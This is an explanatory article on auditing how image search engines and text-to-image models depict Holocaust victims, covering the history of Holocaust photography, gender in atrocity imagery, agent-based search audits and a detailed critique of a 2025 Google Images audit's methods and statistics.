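# Auditing how text-to-image models depict victims of historical atrocities: gender, atrocity context and the lessons of image search audits

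## What is an image audit, and why does it matter how victims are pictured?

An image audit is a systematic test of a computer system from outside. The auditor sends the system requests, collects the resulting pictures and records features such as how many people appear, whether they look like men or women, how old they seem and where they are. Researchers have mostly done this with image search engines. In *Invisible in Search?*, for example, Makhortykh, Rohrbach and Sydorova (2025) searched Google for "Holocaust victim" and "Holocaust victims" in many languages and got back mostly men, mostly in camps, under arrest or dead. An auditor can send the same kind of request to a text-to-image model, an AI model that turns a written description into a picture.

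In *Algorithmic Auditing, the Holocaust, and Search Engine Bias*, Makhortykh explains that researchers study what search engines return because search companies keep their code and databases closed. Makhortykh, Zucker and colleagues (2023), in *Shall androids dream of genocides?*, explain that an auditor without inside access can write software that imitates a human user, or recruit ordinary people to share the results they see. Some text-to-image models are more open than any search engine, since anyone can download the model's files and run them (these are called open-weight models). But the files are billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them who will appear in a picture of a prisoner, so an auditor still has to generate the picture and look at it.

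### Finding a picture and making one

An image search engine finds pictures that already exist. Programs called crawlers move from page to page across the web, and the engine stores the pictures they find in an index, along with each picture's caption and file name and the title and text of its page. When a user types a query, the engine compares it with those words, and to some extent with what software recognises in the picture itself, then ranks the matches by estimated relevance. According to Makhortykh and colleagues' Google audit, the engine looks for results among pages in the language of the query and also favours results that suit the user's location, so a search in Hebrew from Israel and one in Italian from Italy draw on different sets of pictures. Somebody made each retrieved image, and at least in principle a user can trace it to the page it came from and perhaps to an archive.

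A text-to-image model makes a new picture, called a generated image, and any person it shows may never have existed. Its developers first collect a very large number of captioned images, many of them from the web. In the most common design, called diffusion, they add varying amounts of random noise to each image and train a neural network to estimate that noise from the noisy image and the caption. To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise. The network estimates what to remove to get a picture that fits the prompt (the user's written request), the software removes part of it, and these two steps repeat, often dozens of times. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise. With the same model, settings and prompt, a new seed gives a new picture, perhaps with a different face or setting. Some newer products build an image piece by piece, much as a language model builds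 a sentence, but they are also trained on captioned pictures and involve a random draw.

So both kinds of system depend on the pictures people put online and the words others write beside them. For the Holocaust, Nazi Germany's murder of nearly six million Jews, that material has an awkward history.

### Who took the photographs

Crew's review of recent historical work, *Photographing Sites of Nazi Violence, 1933–1945*, reports that perpetrators took by far the most photographs at these sites. At the Mauthausen concentration camp, only the identification department was allowed to use cameras. Its pictures, usually meant for superiors, show a smoothly running operation and seldom show violence. Johann Niemann, deputy commandant of the Sobibor extermination camp, had himself photographed with a horse, a dog and good gloves. In his collection, victims appear only as silhouettes in the background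 of a few photographs.

The best-known set is the Auschwitz Album, in which SS photographers recorded the arrival of Hungarian Jews in 1944. Lili Jacob, a survivor, found it by accident in a barracks at another camp and recognised murdered relatives in its 197 photographs. Crew reports that more photographs exist of Auschwitz than of all the other major extermination centres combined, and this is one reason Auschwitz has come to represent the Holocaust as a whole.

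Victims seldom had cameras. In the Łódź ghetto, the Jewish council employed two photographers, Mendel Grossman and Henryk Ross, to show the Germans how productive the ghetto was. Both men also secretly photographed the deportations. Milton's 1983 paper *The Camera as Weapon* recounts that Grossman cut holes in his coat pockets so he could work the camera underneath. He made some 10,000 pictures and died in a labour camp. In Ravensbrück, the women's concentration camp, a Polish prisoner named Joanna Szydlowska photographed fellow prisoners a year after camp doctors had deliberately infected their wounds. Another inmate, Germaine Tillion, smuggled the film out in a tin of dried milk. Such pictures are rare, especially ones taken by women. Crew notes that the photographic perspective of women is missing altogether in Łódź.

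The armies that liberated the camps took the pictures that most people now remember. British and American commanders encouraged soldiers to photograph what they found, for the public at home, for the coming trials and for the re-education of Germans. *Flashes of Memory*, an exhibition by Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, describes how Soviet film crews reached Auschwitz a week late and reconstructed the liberation, and how the US Army had former prisoners act out camp scenes. Even the unstaged pictures mislead about what the camps were like before liberation. Agostinho (2011), in *The Gendered Visuality of Liberation*, cites Hannah Arendt's objection that they show the camps in their final collapse. The starved bodies that outraged the Allies were, she argued, a product of the last months of the war, while the extermination had been carried out with gas. Weckel, in *Liberated on Film*,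 likewise traces misconceptions about the camps to the use of liberation footage to illustrate earlier events.

Other pictures date from before the war, when Jewish families sat for portraits and photographed weddings and holidays like everyone else. On the eve of the war, a child health organisation commissioned Grossman to make an album of Jewish children's portraits, which soon became a memorial to those who died. Only a caption marks the child in such a portrait as a victim. Without one, a search engine can hardly connect the portrait with the words "Holocaust victim", and a model can hardly learn the connection.

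Photographs of victims have long been poorly captioned. Milton found that archives filed them under headings as broad as "atrocities" and "victims". Two archives dated one picture of Jewish refugees to 1938, while two others dated it to 1941. She partly blamed this disorder for the constant reuse of the same few photographs.

### Women as symbols

*Gender and atrocity* (2000), by Barbie Zelizer, a media scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, examines the many pictures of women in the press of 1945 and has shaped most later work on the subject. Women appeared in the liberation photographs as victims, survivors, witnesses and perpetrators, but each role was shown in a narrow range of ways. In Agostinho's account of the argument, photographers and editors favoured the frail body, the nurturing mother and, at the other extreme, the cruel female guard. Readers saw brutality against women as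 "doubly atrocious", so pictures of it strengthened the Allied case. Quieter pictures, such as one from Bergen-Belsen dated 28 April 1945 that shows survivors peeling potatoes in a barracks, reassured viewers that life would go on.

Zelizer argues that photographs either heavily emphasised women's femininity, as in pictures of mothers clasping children, or turned women into bodies without a gender. Her statements can therefore sound contradictory. Makhortykh and colleagues quote her as writing that evidence of gender "literally leaked from the photographs", while Fenner, reporting on one of her lectures for a Minnesota student newspaper, quotes her as saying that the pictures "neutralize evidence of their gender". Agostinho explains both kinds of picture by arguing that the Allies wanted a universal story of Nazi crime. Showing a recognisably female prisoner could make the story seem less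 universal, but the conventional associations of womanhood with weakness were too useful to give up.

The pictures left out most of what women had lived through and rarely showed their resistance, heroism or independence. Ravensbrück is the clearest example. It stayed outside the Western stock of images because it was a women's camp, which could not be taken as the general experience, and because the Red Army liberated it. A Soviet commission attached ten photographs to its report on the camp, but they have apparently never been found. The problem extends beyond the liberators' photographs. In the abstract for *(Re)Framing Gender* (2023), a public lecture from the USC Dornsife Center for Advanced Genocide Research, the humanities scholar Dorota Glowacka finds conventional ideas of femininity in perpetrators' photographs and in clandestine ghetto photographs too.

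Gender concerns men as well as women, and Pine points out in *Gender and the Holocaust* that a gendered view of the history shows how persecutors targeted both sexes. In pictures, the male prisoner tends to stand for prisoners in general. Agostinho quotes the German scholar Sigrid Jacobeit as saying that the public thinks of the camps as male. There are therefore two conflicting traditions, one that presents women and children as the emblematic victims and one that treats the typical inmate as a man. Makhortykh and colleagues expected Google's image results to follow the first tradition, but the results did not.

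Zelizer's claim is about what the pictures of women were used for, so counting women cannot confirm or refute it. Women could make up half the people in a set of images and still all be shown as weeping mothers.

### After the corpses

Milton complained in 1983 that historians and television used pictures of heaped bodies so thoughtlessly that atrocity had become commonplace. Museum curators have since come to agree. The killers took many of these pictures without the consent of the people in them, and displaying them can repeat the humiliation. Curators have therefore shifted their focus towards the lives victims led before the war and what survivors and their descendants did afterwards.

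In *Reinstated Dignity*, Benedik (2023) examined all 87 accessible web exhibitions by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, the Auschwitz-Birkenau State Museum and Yad Vashem. Only 17 contained graphic depictions of violence, and most of these depictions were survivors' own testimony, chiefly drawings. He was more critical of how the exhibitions credited images and how they were written. Only 31 named the maker of even one image, and some texts described gas chambers in the perpetrators' own vocabulary of efficiency.

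The change is also uneven. Ljiljana Radonić, in *From “Double Genocide” to “the New Jews”*, studied memorial museums in Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Croatia and found that they tended to reserve individual stories and private photographs for "our" victims, and to treat Jews, and even more so Roma, differently. The web at large has not followed the museums. The Washington museum's public image database held 115 liberation photographs of corpses among 2,552 items when Benedik examined it. The museum used such pictures in only one online exhibition, while other history sites, including Wikipedia, used them widely. A crawler or a developer gathering training images collects from all of these pages, so the curators' restraint affects only the images taken from their own.

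One argument for showing photographs of atrocity is that they are evidence. Susan Sontag, whom Makhortykh and colleagues cite, credited images with more immediacy and authority than any verbal account. Someone who didn't know the history could not learn from a page of family portraits that these people had been murdered. But when nearly every picture shows a prisoner or a corpse, the victims are reduced to illustrations of suffering, and the argument is that viewers then find it harder to feel for them as people. That claim about viewers rests on the reasoning behind museum practice; the Google audit examined pictures and did not test how anyone responded to them.

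To measure the proportion, an auditor needs a rule for what counts. Makhortykh and colleagues use the term atrocity context for a setting that shows people imprisoned, arrested, deported, held in a camp or dead. This excludes a pre-war portrait, whatever happened to the sitter later. Most camp photographs qualify, but the rule depends on what a viewer can recognise. One picture in the Auschwitz Album shows women and children in a small stand of trees at an extermination camp, but a viewer who does not know the album may see a family outing.

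Their other central term is aesthetic bias, the tendency to repeat the dominant ways of picturing a group. The bias is a pattern across many images, so every photograph in a biased set may be authentic and correctly captioned. Which ways are dominant depends on the source, since the newspapers of 1945, a museum in Jerusalem and a Wikipedia page have each shown victims differently. The authors are concerned with who is left out, because people are less likely to remember victims they never see.

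Text-to-image models have learned from some mixture of all this, and for most of them nobody outside the company knows the mixture. When someone asks such a model to depict the victims of a historical atrocity, who appears, and in what setting? Researchers developed image audits for pictures that already exist, so how must the method change to produce reliable results for generated ones?

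## How have researchers audited image search engines?

Occupations were an early subject of image audits. They suit the method because governments count the women and men in each job, so auditors can compare the images with those counts.

### Jobs, where somebody has counted

Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, asked whether women's share of Google's image results for each occupation matched their share of its workforce. They started from the 535 occupations in the US labour statistics and dropped those without an obvious search term or with gendered names, such as tailor and seamstress, which left 96. In July 2013 they downloaded the top 100 images for each occupation and had three online workers label every image for whether it showed one person, several or none, and whether they were women, men or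 children. Such labels record perceived gender, the gender a viewer assigns to someone from appearance.

The researchers dropped more than half of the 96 occupations because of labelling problems. Most of the firefighters were dark silhouettes in uniform, and the labellers often disagreed about them. Pictures for "hairdresser" usually included the client, and searches for "dishwasher" mostly returned machines. The researchers considered asking the labellers whether the person in a picture did the job, but decided the answers would depend on the labellers' own ideas of who does such work. An auditor of atrocity photographs has much the same problem when one shows both prisoners and guards.

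For the 45 occupations that remained, Kay and colleagues estimated that a job done by equal numbers of women and men would have about 45% women in its image results (95% confidence interval 39% to 48%). They found weaker evidence that the results also exaggerated stereotypes, making male-dominated jobs look even more male than they are.

Kay and colleagues noticed a problem that their counts did not measure. Many of the women pictured as construction workers were sexualised caricatures who had almost certainly never worked on a building site. A second set of ratings confirmed a milder version of this problem across jobs. Raters judged people whose gender matched the majority in an occupation to be more professional, competent and trustworthy. The researchers could not tell whether the pictures of the minority gender were worse or the raters were prejudiced.

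They also tested whether the pictures change what people believe. Participants estimated the percentage of women in a job, waited two weeks, looked at search results whose gender balance the researchers had altered, and immediately estimated again. On average, the pictures accounted for about 7% of the second estimate. The effect was small, but the participants' first estimates had been fairly accurate, so they had good reason to stick to them.

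Researchers can use labour statistics to measure how far image search results depart from the workforce, but not to decide what a search engine ought to show. Kay and colleagues set out three options (leave the exaggeration alone, match the workforce, or show equal numbers of women and men) and did not choose between them. Munson told the University of Washington (2015) that designers should at least be aware of the consequences and choose consciously. For historical victims, even the baseline for measuring the gap is disputed.

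### One word in 58 countries

Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, compared image search results between countries rather than against job statistics. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis searched Google for "person", which specifies no gender, in each country's local language. The assistant used a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country, cleared the browser history between searches and counted the women and men in the first 100 images. The researchers planned to cover all 153 countries in the World Economic Forum's 2020 index of gender inequality, but the VPN worked for only 37 of them in August 2021. A second assistant repeated the searches that November and reached 52 countries, which brought the total to 58.

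The more unequal a country was on the index, the larger the share of men in its results tended to be. In the November round, men made up about 90% of the people shown in Hungary and Turkey, about half in Iceland and Finland, and about 30% in Belgium.

Language and country mostly changed together in this design, so if a search in Turkey returned pictures of mostly men, the cause might be the Turkish word or the Turkish location. Vlasceanu and Amodio checked one part of this and found no significant difference between languages with and without gendered nouns. Each national figure also seems to rest on one person's search per round, and two identical searches can return different pictures.

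Their experiments on viewers used jobs that few people know anything about (chandler, draper, peruker and lapidary). Participants saw a mocked-up page of Google results showing either 90% men or equal numbers of men and women, and then chose between a male and a female applicant. Those who had seen mostly men were more likely to imagine a man in the job and to hire one. In further experiments, pages with 70% women shifted choices towards women. The decisions were hypothetical and each experiment had only about 130 participants, but seeing a single page was enough to change their choices. Someone who searches for a massacre they have barely heard of is arguably in a similar position, with little prior knowledge to weigh against the pictures. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) concluded more broadly, in *Online images amplify gender bias*, that the rise of images online makes gender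 bias significantly worse.

### Sending software to search

Searching by hand is slow, and a person can appear to be in only one country at a time. Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa, who later audited Holocaust images, instead used virtual agents, which are automated browsers that imitate a human user. Researchers call this method agent-based auditing.

Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman (2021), in *Scaling up Search Engine Audits*, describe how automated agents collect image search results. Each agent is an ordinary copy of Chrome or Firefox with two extensions, one that types, clicks and scrolls, and another that sends a copy of every page to a server. The agent deletes its cookies, history and other stored data, opens the search engine's home page and waits for the start of the next minute. It then enters the query and scrolls until enough images have loaded (usually at least 50), and deletes the stored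 data again. All agents start the next query seven minutes after the first one began.

The cleaning controls for personalisation, in which an engine adjusts results to a user's location or past behaviour. Agents with no history, running on rented machines in the same data centre, should all look like similar new users to the engine. The audit therefore describes what an anonymous new user sees, and someone with years of search history may see different results.

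Synchronising the agents' searches controls for changes over time, since results shift as news breaks and engines update their indexes. If one agent searched Google at noon and another searched Bing that evening, the delay could explain differences between their results.

Identical searches made at the same moment can return different results, because engines test different rankings on different users. Researchers can account for this by running many identical agents and pooling their results. For *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI*, Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa (2021) had agents search six engines simultaneously for "artificial intelligence". On Bing, the top ten results from 30 agents included 16 different images in total, so a single search would have missed at least six. On Baidu, the largest Chinese engine, 29 agents found only ten different images.

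Researchers can repeat an audit to check whether its findings last. Ulloa and colleagues ran 15 collections between February 2020 and May 2021, several of which repeated earlier ones with the same queries.

Researchers can also collect results in simpler ways. Some companies offer an application programming interface (API), which lets software request data directly, but its results sometimes differ from those on the public website. Volunteers can install tracking software that records what real users see, but researchers can't easily make them all search at the same second from the same city.

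The main practical problem with agents is that search engines try to block them. Yandex, the largest Russian engine, demands a captcha after a limited number of searches from one IP address, and Google detected agents in Chrome more often than agents in Firefox. In the "artificial intelligence" audit, 178 of 200 agents finished. In a related audit of video search, *Auditing Source Diversity Bias in Video Search Results Using Virtual Agents* (2021), all 34 Yandex agents finished for some queries, but for others Yandex banned all but ten. Results pooled from ten agents cover less of the random variation than results pooled from 34, so an audit needs to report how many agents finished.

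The "artificial intelligence" audit also had no benchmark comparable to labour statistics, since there is no true share of robots that should look male or white. Makhortykh and colleagues therefore treated "unequal retrievability" as the sign of bias, meaning that a search returns images with some features more readily than others. In practice, this makes equality the standard, which is easier to defend for imaginary robots than for the prisoners of a particular camp.

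### Four engines and the size of a face

Ulloa, Richter and colleagues (2022), in *Representativeness and face-ism*, combined the neutral query with the agents. They ran 240 agents from London, Ohio and northern California on Google, Bing, Baidu and Yandex, with ten identical agents for every combination of engine, place and browser. The agents collected the top 100 images for "person", "man" and "woman", each with and without "intelligent", on 12 March 2021 and again five days later.

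For the query "person", Google showed women and men about equally often. The odds favoured men by about four to one on Bing and women by about four and a half to one on Baidu, while Yandex's results were by far the most male. When the query was "intelligent person", the share of women on Google fell to about 30%, an imbalance that an audit of Google using only "person" would have missed.

The study also measured how pictures frame people. Psychologists coined the term "face-ism" in 1983 for the tendency of media images to show more of men's faces and more of women's bodies. Experiments have linked a prominent face to higher ratings for traits such as intelligence and ambition. The face-ism index is the height of the head divided by the height of the visible body, so a tight portrait scores near 1 and a full-length figure much lower. Google's results for "person" showed women and men in balanced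 numbers, but women scored lower on the index, and the gap was about three times as large for "intelligent person". On Yandex, women scored higher than men for "person", and on Bing the gap was too small to be statistically significant.

Amazon's Rekognition software located the faces and assigned a gender to each. A research assistant then checked every image and corrected the errors; about 92% of the female labels and 94% of the male labels had been right. Ulloa and colleagues excluded images with no face (17%) and with several faces (14%). This does little harm to a study of the word "person", but in a collection of atrocity photographs the same rule would exclude pictures of columns of deportees and crowded barracks.

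Browser, location and round made no significant difference. But all three locations were in English-speaking countries and the rounds were less than a week apart, so this doesn't show that results would be equally stable across languages or years.

### Searching for "Holocaust"

Auditors of image searches about a historical event first have to check whether each image shows that event. In late February 2020, Makhortykh and his colleagues used their 200 agents to search for "Holocaust" on Baidu, Bing, DuckDuckGo, Google, Yahoo and Yandex. For each engine, they took the 50 images that appeared most often across the agents and looked them up in the online collections of the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. If they could not find an image there, they used reverse image search, which finds other pages with the same picture. They recorded whether each image concerned the Holocaust, and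 which aspect and site it showed.

Depending on the engine, between 6% and 35% of the images were unrelated to the Holocaust. Baidu had the highest share, with many results about death metal and exploitation films. The other engines' irrelevant results were mostly photographs of other atrocities, such as the suppression of the Mau Mau uprising in the 1950s. Several engines ranked highly a photograph of Russian children behind barbed wire in a Finnish-run camp in Petrozavodsk. A labeller judging by eye would probably have accepted it as a Holocaust photograph.

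On every engine except Bing, more than half of the camp images came from Auschwitz. There were none from Sobibor or Chelmno, and only one or two pictures showed places in Eastern Europe where the killers shot their victims. Makhortykh could not say whether the ranking or the available images caused this imbalance. Crew's finding that Auschwitz left more photographs than all the other major extermination centres combined suggests that the available images explain much of it. Western engines mostly returned historical scenes, while Baidu and Yandex tended to return monuments and museums. Only Google and Baidu returned any pictures of Jewish life before the war.

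Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa (2021), in *Hey, Google, is it what the Holocaust looked like?*, extended the comparison to Russian queries. Commemoration and the liberation of the camps were common themes, but otherwise the pictures varied substantially with both engine and language. In a conference paper on the same audit, *Hey, Google, Is it What the Holocaust Really Looked Like?* (2021), Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa sorted the problems into four kinds of bias:

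- Misattribution: a picture of something else appears as a picture of the Holocaust, like the children in Petrozavodsk.
- Trivialisation: the results treat the event lightly. Posters for exploitation films would be an example.
- Revisionism: the results deny or distort what happened. The agents did retrieve material that promoted Holocaust denial.
- Over-representation: one site or aspect takes up a disproportionate share of the results, as Auschwitz does.

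Misattribution, over-representation, and denial or trivialisation call for different kinds of evidence. Researchers can use an archive to establish whether an individual photograph is misattributed. To identify over-representation, they have to examine a whole set of images and have some idea of what the right proportion would be. To recognise denial or trivialisation, coders have to interpret what a picture means, and a caption can make a harmless photograph serve a denier's argument.

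The coding covered events and places but not whether the people pictured were women or men. Only the studies of searches for jobs and "persons" looked at gender until 2025, when Makhortykh and colleagues examined it in Google's images of Holocaust victims.

### The same search a year later

*Does it get better with time?* (Makhortykh, Urman and colleagues, 2024) compares two rounds of searches for "Holocaust" on Google, Bing and Yandex, the first in 2020 and the second on 18 March 2021. The first round used 33 or 34 agents per engine and the second used 20, all of them in Frankfurt.

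Search results were more relevant in 2021 than in 2020. On Bing, the weakest of the three in 2020, the share of images that concerned the Holocaust rose from 91% to 100%. But the share of relevant images that were historical photographs, meaning pictures taken during the Holocaust or just after liberation, fell from 85% to 60% on Google and from 98% to 85% on Bing, as pictures of present-day memorial sites replaced them. On Yandex this share rose, though from a lower starting point. Auschwitz became even more dominant and by 2021 accounted for 55% of the camp images on Bing, 72% on Yandex and 76% on Google. Images of the aftermath of mass murder, absent from Bing's results in 2020, had become one of its largest categories.

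Makhortykh and colleagues call this "epistemic instability", meaning that what a user learns about the event from the same query depends on when they search. They suggest that engines favour news outlets, which write about current commemorations, and that the promotion of Holocaust tourism may also contribute. The audit did not test either explanation.

With 50 images per engine, the fall on Google amounts to about a dozen pictures, and two dates are too few to separate a trend from ordinary fluctuation. Two coders labelled the aspects of the Holocaust shown in the 2020 images and agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A single coder labelled the 2021 images, so an apparent change in the results could instead reflect a change in how coders applied the categories.

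*Does it get better with time?* (Makhortykh, Urman and colleagues, 2023), an earlier conference version, covered all six engines and used the query in both Latin and Cyrillic script. Antisemitic content was more visible in the Cyrillic results, so an audit in one language would have understated the problem. Because the agents' location was fixed, the effect of language is not mixed up with the effect of country, as it was in the "person" study.

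Anyone who wants to audit a text-to-image model in the same way needs an equivalent for each of these parts, or a reason to do without it:

| Part of the design | Purpose |
|---|---|
| A query that does not specify the feature under study | Leaves the choice of who appears to the system |
| Several wordings of the query | Shows whether a result depends on one word |
| Separate control of language and country | Keeps the effect of the words apart from the effect of the place |
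| Clean browsers | Remove the influence of earlier searches |
| Simultaneous searches | Prevent a change over time from looking like a difference between engines |
| Many identical agents | Measure random variation between identical requests |
| Repeated rounds | Show whether a finding lasts |
| A fixed number of top results | Sets the same cut-off for every engine |
| Several labellers and a measure of their agreement | Shows how far the labels depend on who assigns them |
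| A search for each picture in an archive | Catches misattributed images |
| A standard of comparison | Gives grounds for calling a share too high or too low |

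## What did Google Images show for Holocaust victims?

Makhortykh and colleagues published their audit of Google's images of Holocaust victims on 25 November 2025. As far as they knew, nobody had yet studied how search engines depict the victims of any genocide. They found that Google showed mostly men, mostly in atrocity context. They had not expected this, and the results supported only half of one of their six hypotheses. They also misstate what a few of the numbers behind the finding mean.

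### Collecting the pictures

The team used a VPN to search by hand for "Holocaust victim" and "Holocaust victims" from 35 countries, 24 of them in Europe. They searched in each country's official languages and sometimes in its second most common language. Before each search, they checked that their internet address belonged to the intended country, and they left out locations where it did not. They cleaned the browser after every query and kept the top 50 images.

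The supplement lists 88 sets of results in 27 languages. Every query returned 50 images except a Ukrainian one sent from Poland, which returned 31, for a total of 4,381. The number of images per country varies with its languages and their grammar. Austria has a single set of 50 because the German word *Opfer* is both singular and plural, while multilingual Belgium and Switzerland have 250 images each. The wording also varies, as the Polish query referred to the extermination of the Jews rather than the "Holocaust". One of the two Swedish queries appears as "förintelsens offer.htm", so either half of Sweden's images come from a malformed search, or this is only the name of a saved file and both Swedish sets come from the same words.

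The team saved one page of results per query, so the data cannot show how much results vary between identical searches. The same three researchers avoided this problem in *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation* (Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova, 2026) by having 20 agents send the same queries about parliaments at the same time. An earlier version of that study, *Finding the white male* (2024), reports substantial random variation between searches, although women stayed in the minority throughout. The Holocaust paper also gives no date for its searches, which matters because the team's earlier work found that results for "Holocaust" can change a good deal within a year.

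The team searched in Arabic from France, Germany, Israel and Saudi Arabia, and in Russian from Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. Comparing these searches could show whether the language or the location changes the pictures, but the analysis does not make this comparison. Its statistical models group the results only by country, so the figures for Israel mix Hebrew and Arabic searches.

### Labelling by software

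The audit used Amazon's Rekognition to label some 36,000 faces. According to Amazon's *DetectFaces* documentation, the program detects up to the 100 largest faces in a picture and works best when they face the camera. For each face it can return a gender, an age range, scores for eight emotions and a separate label for smiling. Makhortykh and colleagues reduced the age range to a single estimated age and used 18 as the limit for minors.

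These figures exclude people whose faces are not visible. A photograph of a column of deportees seen from behind therefore adds nothing to them, and a photograph of a mass grave may not either.

The gender label is a guess based on appearance. AWS's *Gender* page gives the example of a male actor who might be labelled female because of his wig and earrings. Women in camp photographs might be labelled male, since many of them have shaved heads. According to AWS's *Emotion* page, the emotion labels likewise describe a person's expression, not their state of mind, so someone pretending to be sad would count as sad.

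The team used Aya Vision 32B, a multimodal model (one that takes in images as well as text), to classify the images by atrocity context. Its maker, Cohere, gave Makhortykh free research credits. One of the authors, an expert on Holocaust memory, labelled a set of images by hand, and the model reached a macro F1 score of 0.89 against those labels. An F1 score combines the share of images the model put in a category that belonged there with the share of images belonging there that it found. The macro version gives each category equal weight.

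A score of 0.89 means the model's labels closely matched one expert's, but it does not show whether the errors were mostly false detections of atrocity or missed ones. The paper also does not give the size of the test set or say whether a second expert would have chosen the same labels.

### The six hypotheses

The hypotheses drew on research about memorials, news photographs and earlier image audits.

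| | Expectation | Reasoning | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | Women and children appear more often than adult men | Memorials and newspapers have treated them as the emblematic victims | Not supported |
| H2 | Women show more warmth and less competence than men | A common stereotype sees women as warm but less competent | Supported for warmth only |
| H3 | Fewer images show victims in atrocity context than outside it | Museums have moved away from such pictures | Not supported |
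| H4 | More images contain people in countries with more memorial sites and more victims | Where Holocaust memory matters more, people try harder to show victims as human beings | No link with sites; the reverse for victims |
| H5 | Fewer images show atrocity in countries with more memorial sites | The same | No link |
| H6 | A country's gender equality today affects the balance of women and men | Earlier audits found such links for other queries | No link |

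### Men, women and children

Women made up 40.3% of the adult faces, and their share was below half in every country. Minors made up 14.4% of all faces, and the average estimated age was 28.4.

The 40.3% appears to describe only adult faces, though the paper is not explicit about this. In the regression table, the gender model covers 30,789 faces and the age model covers 36,009. The difference is 14.5% of the total, almost exactly the share of minors, so the team apparently left minors out of the gender model.

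They mistakenly write that 20.1% of the minors are girls and about 10.1% are boys. Rekognition assigns every face one of two genders, so those shares should add up to 100%. The figures do fit if 20.1% of the female faces and 10.1% of the male faces belong to minors. For minors to make up 14.4% of all faces, about 43% of the faces must then be female. Removing the minors leaves women as about 40% of the adults, which matches the figure the team reports. On this reading, girls make up about 60% of the minors.

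Of every 100 faces, roughly 51 belong to men, 35 to women and 14 to children, and eight or nine of the children are girls. Men clearly outnumber women, but women and children together are almost as numerous as men, so the abstract's phrase "male-dominated" is rather strong.

The gap could partly reflect women whom Rekognition mislabelled as men. *Finding the white male* cites tests in which the software correctly labelled 95% of women and 99% of men, mostly white people. At those rates, the true share of women among the adults would be about 42%. For it to be half, Rekognition would have had to mislabel about one woman in five. An error rate that high would be very surprising for photographs of politicians, where the team compared 300 of Rekognition's labels with their own and found close agreement (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92). It would be less surprising for blurred photographs of prisoners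 with shaved heads, and the audit reports no check of the gender labels for those.

The claim about age has weaker support. Makhortykh and colleagues describe the victims on Google as primarily "older males", but the average estimated age was 28.4, and earlier in the paper they call the people in the pictures relatively young. The men were older only in comparison with the women, by about three and a half years, which puts the two averages near 30 and 26. Even this small gap depends on how well Rekognition estimates age in such photographs, where hunger and illness can make a face look much older than it is. The studies the team cites in support of Rekognition mainly tested how well it detects people and labels their gender.

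Among people estimated to be under 23, women outnumber men. This may reflect the tradition behind the first hypothesis. It could also come from a few portraits that many websites reproduce (Anne Frank's is the obvious candidate), from school groups visiting memorials, or from software that underestimates women's ages. The audit did not identify individuals, so its results don't distinguish between these explanations.

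### Eight faces to a picture

The 4,381 images contain some 36,000 faces, an average of about eight per image, or more if images without faces are excluded. The main models count faces, so a group photograph weighs much more than a portrait. For example, if a page shows 50 portraits of women and one photograph of 75 men in a barracks, 50 of the 51 pictures show women, but women make up only 40% of the faces.

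How much the counting method matters depends on the subject. In their study of parliaments, Rohrbach and colleagues averaged the share of women in each image, so that a crowd counted no more than a portrait. They also calculated the share of women among all the people pictured. For lower chambers, the two methods gave nearly the same answer, about 29% women. But parliamentarians of both sexes sit together, whereas the camps generally held men and women apart. A photograph of prisoners is therefore more likely to show many men and no women, or the reverse, and a few crowded pictures could shift the share calculated from all the people pictured.

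The Holocaust audit calculated an average share of women for each country, but it does not make clear whether that average gives equal weight to each image or to each face. If each image counts equally, the fact that no country's average reached half is some evidence that images of crowds did not create the gap.

The crowds also make the results look more precise than they are. The team reports a 95% confidence interval of 39.4% to 42.4% for women's share. Its model accounts for similarities between results from the same country, but it treats faces within a picture as independent, and does the same for copies of a photograph that appear in different countries. A picture with 75 faces that appeared on 40 pages would supply 3,000 of the 36,000 faces. The standard error would have to be about seven times as large for the interval to include half, which is possible with so much repetition.

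The 40.3% figure needs no sampling margin as a description of the faces on those 88 pages. The margin matters for claims about how Google generally depicts Holocaust victims, including on another day or for a slightly different query.

### Smiles and sadness

The team counts only the second hypothesis as partly confirmed. Rekognition labelled 10.5% of women's faces as smiling, compared with 6.9% of men's. The average happiness score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 12.5 for women and 8.4 for men. These differences are 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations (Cohen's d), below the 0.2 conventionally considered a small effect. With so many faces in the data, even very small differences easily pass a test of statistical significance.

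The team also counted a third expression, calm, as a measure of warmth, but men scored higher on it than women (48.3 versus 41.8, d = −0.18). So two of the three warmth measures fit the hypothesis, and the one with the largest difference contradicts it. Anger and disgust, which the team used as measures of competence, showed no significant difference after correction for nine comparisons.

The largest difference was in sadness, with women looking less sad than men (d = 0.26). Women also looked more fearful (d = 0.17), men looked slightly more confused, and surprise did not differ. When Makhortykh and colleagues introduce their hypothesis, they give sadness as an example of a warm expression, and resilience and defiance as examples of competent ones. In the analysis, they move sadness to a group of "other" emotions. If they had kept to the first definition, the largest difference in the data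 would have counted against their hypothesis.

Calling anger and disgust signs of competence is also strange when the photographs show prisoners. The difference in expressions may arise because women appear more often in family portraits, where people smile for the camera, and less often in photographs of camps, rather than because Google prefers smiling women. Other parts of the data support this explanation.

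### Who appears in the atrocity pictures

The team's third hypothesis, that less than half of the results would show atrocity context, was not supported. About three quarters of the faces (75.7%, 95% confidence interval 69.5% to 81.1%) appeared in atrocity pictures. The estimate is again based on faces (35,997 in total) rather than pictures, so a photograph of deportees on a platform counts many times, and one of bodies with no visible face does not count at all.

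Errors by Aya Vision are unlikely to have produced this majority. If a tenth of all the faces were in pictures that the model had wrongly labelled as atrocity, the share would still be about two thirds. Crowds are a bigger concern, because the share counts faces rather than images. If only half the images with faces showed atrocity, those images would have to contain about three times as many faces on average as the others, which is possible but seems unlikely. The paper's best-supported finding is that Google mostly shows these people imprisoned, under arrest or dead.

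The paper's coefficients indicate that younger men appear in atrocity context more often than younger women in these pictures, and that the difference shrinks with age. The paper also concludes that the difference shrinks, but it states that younger women appear in atrocity context more often.

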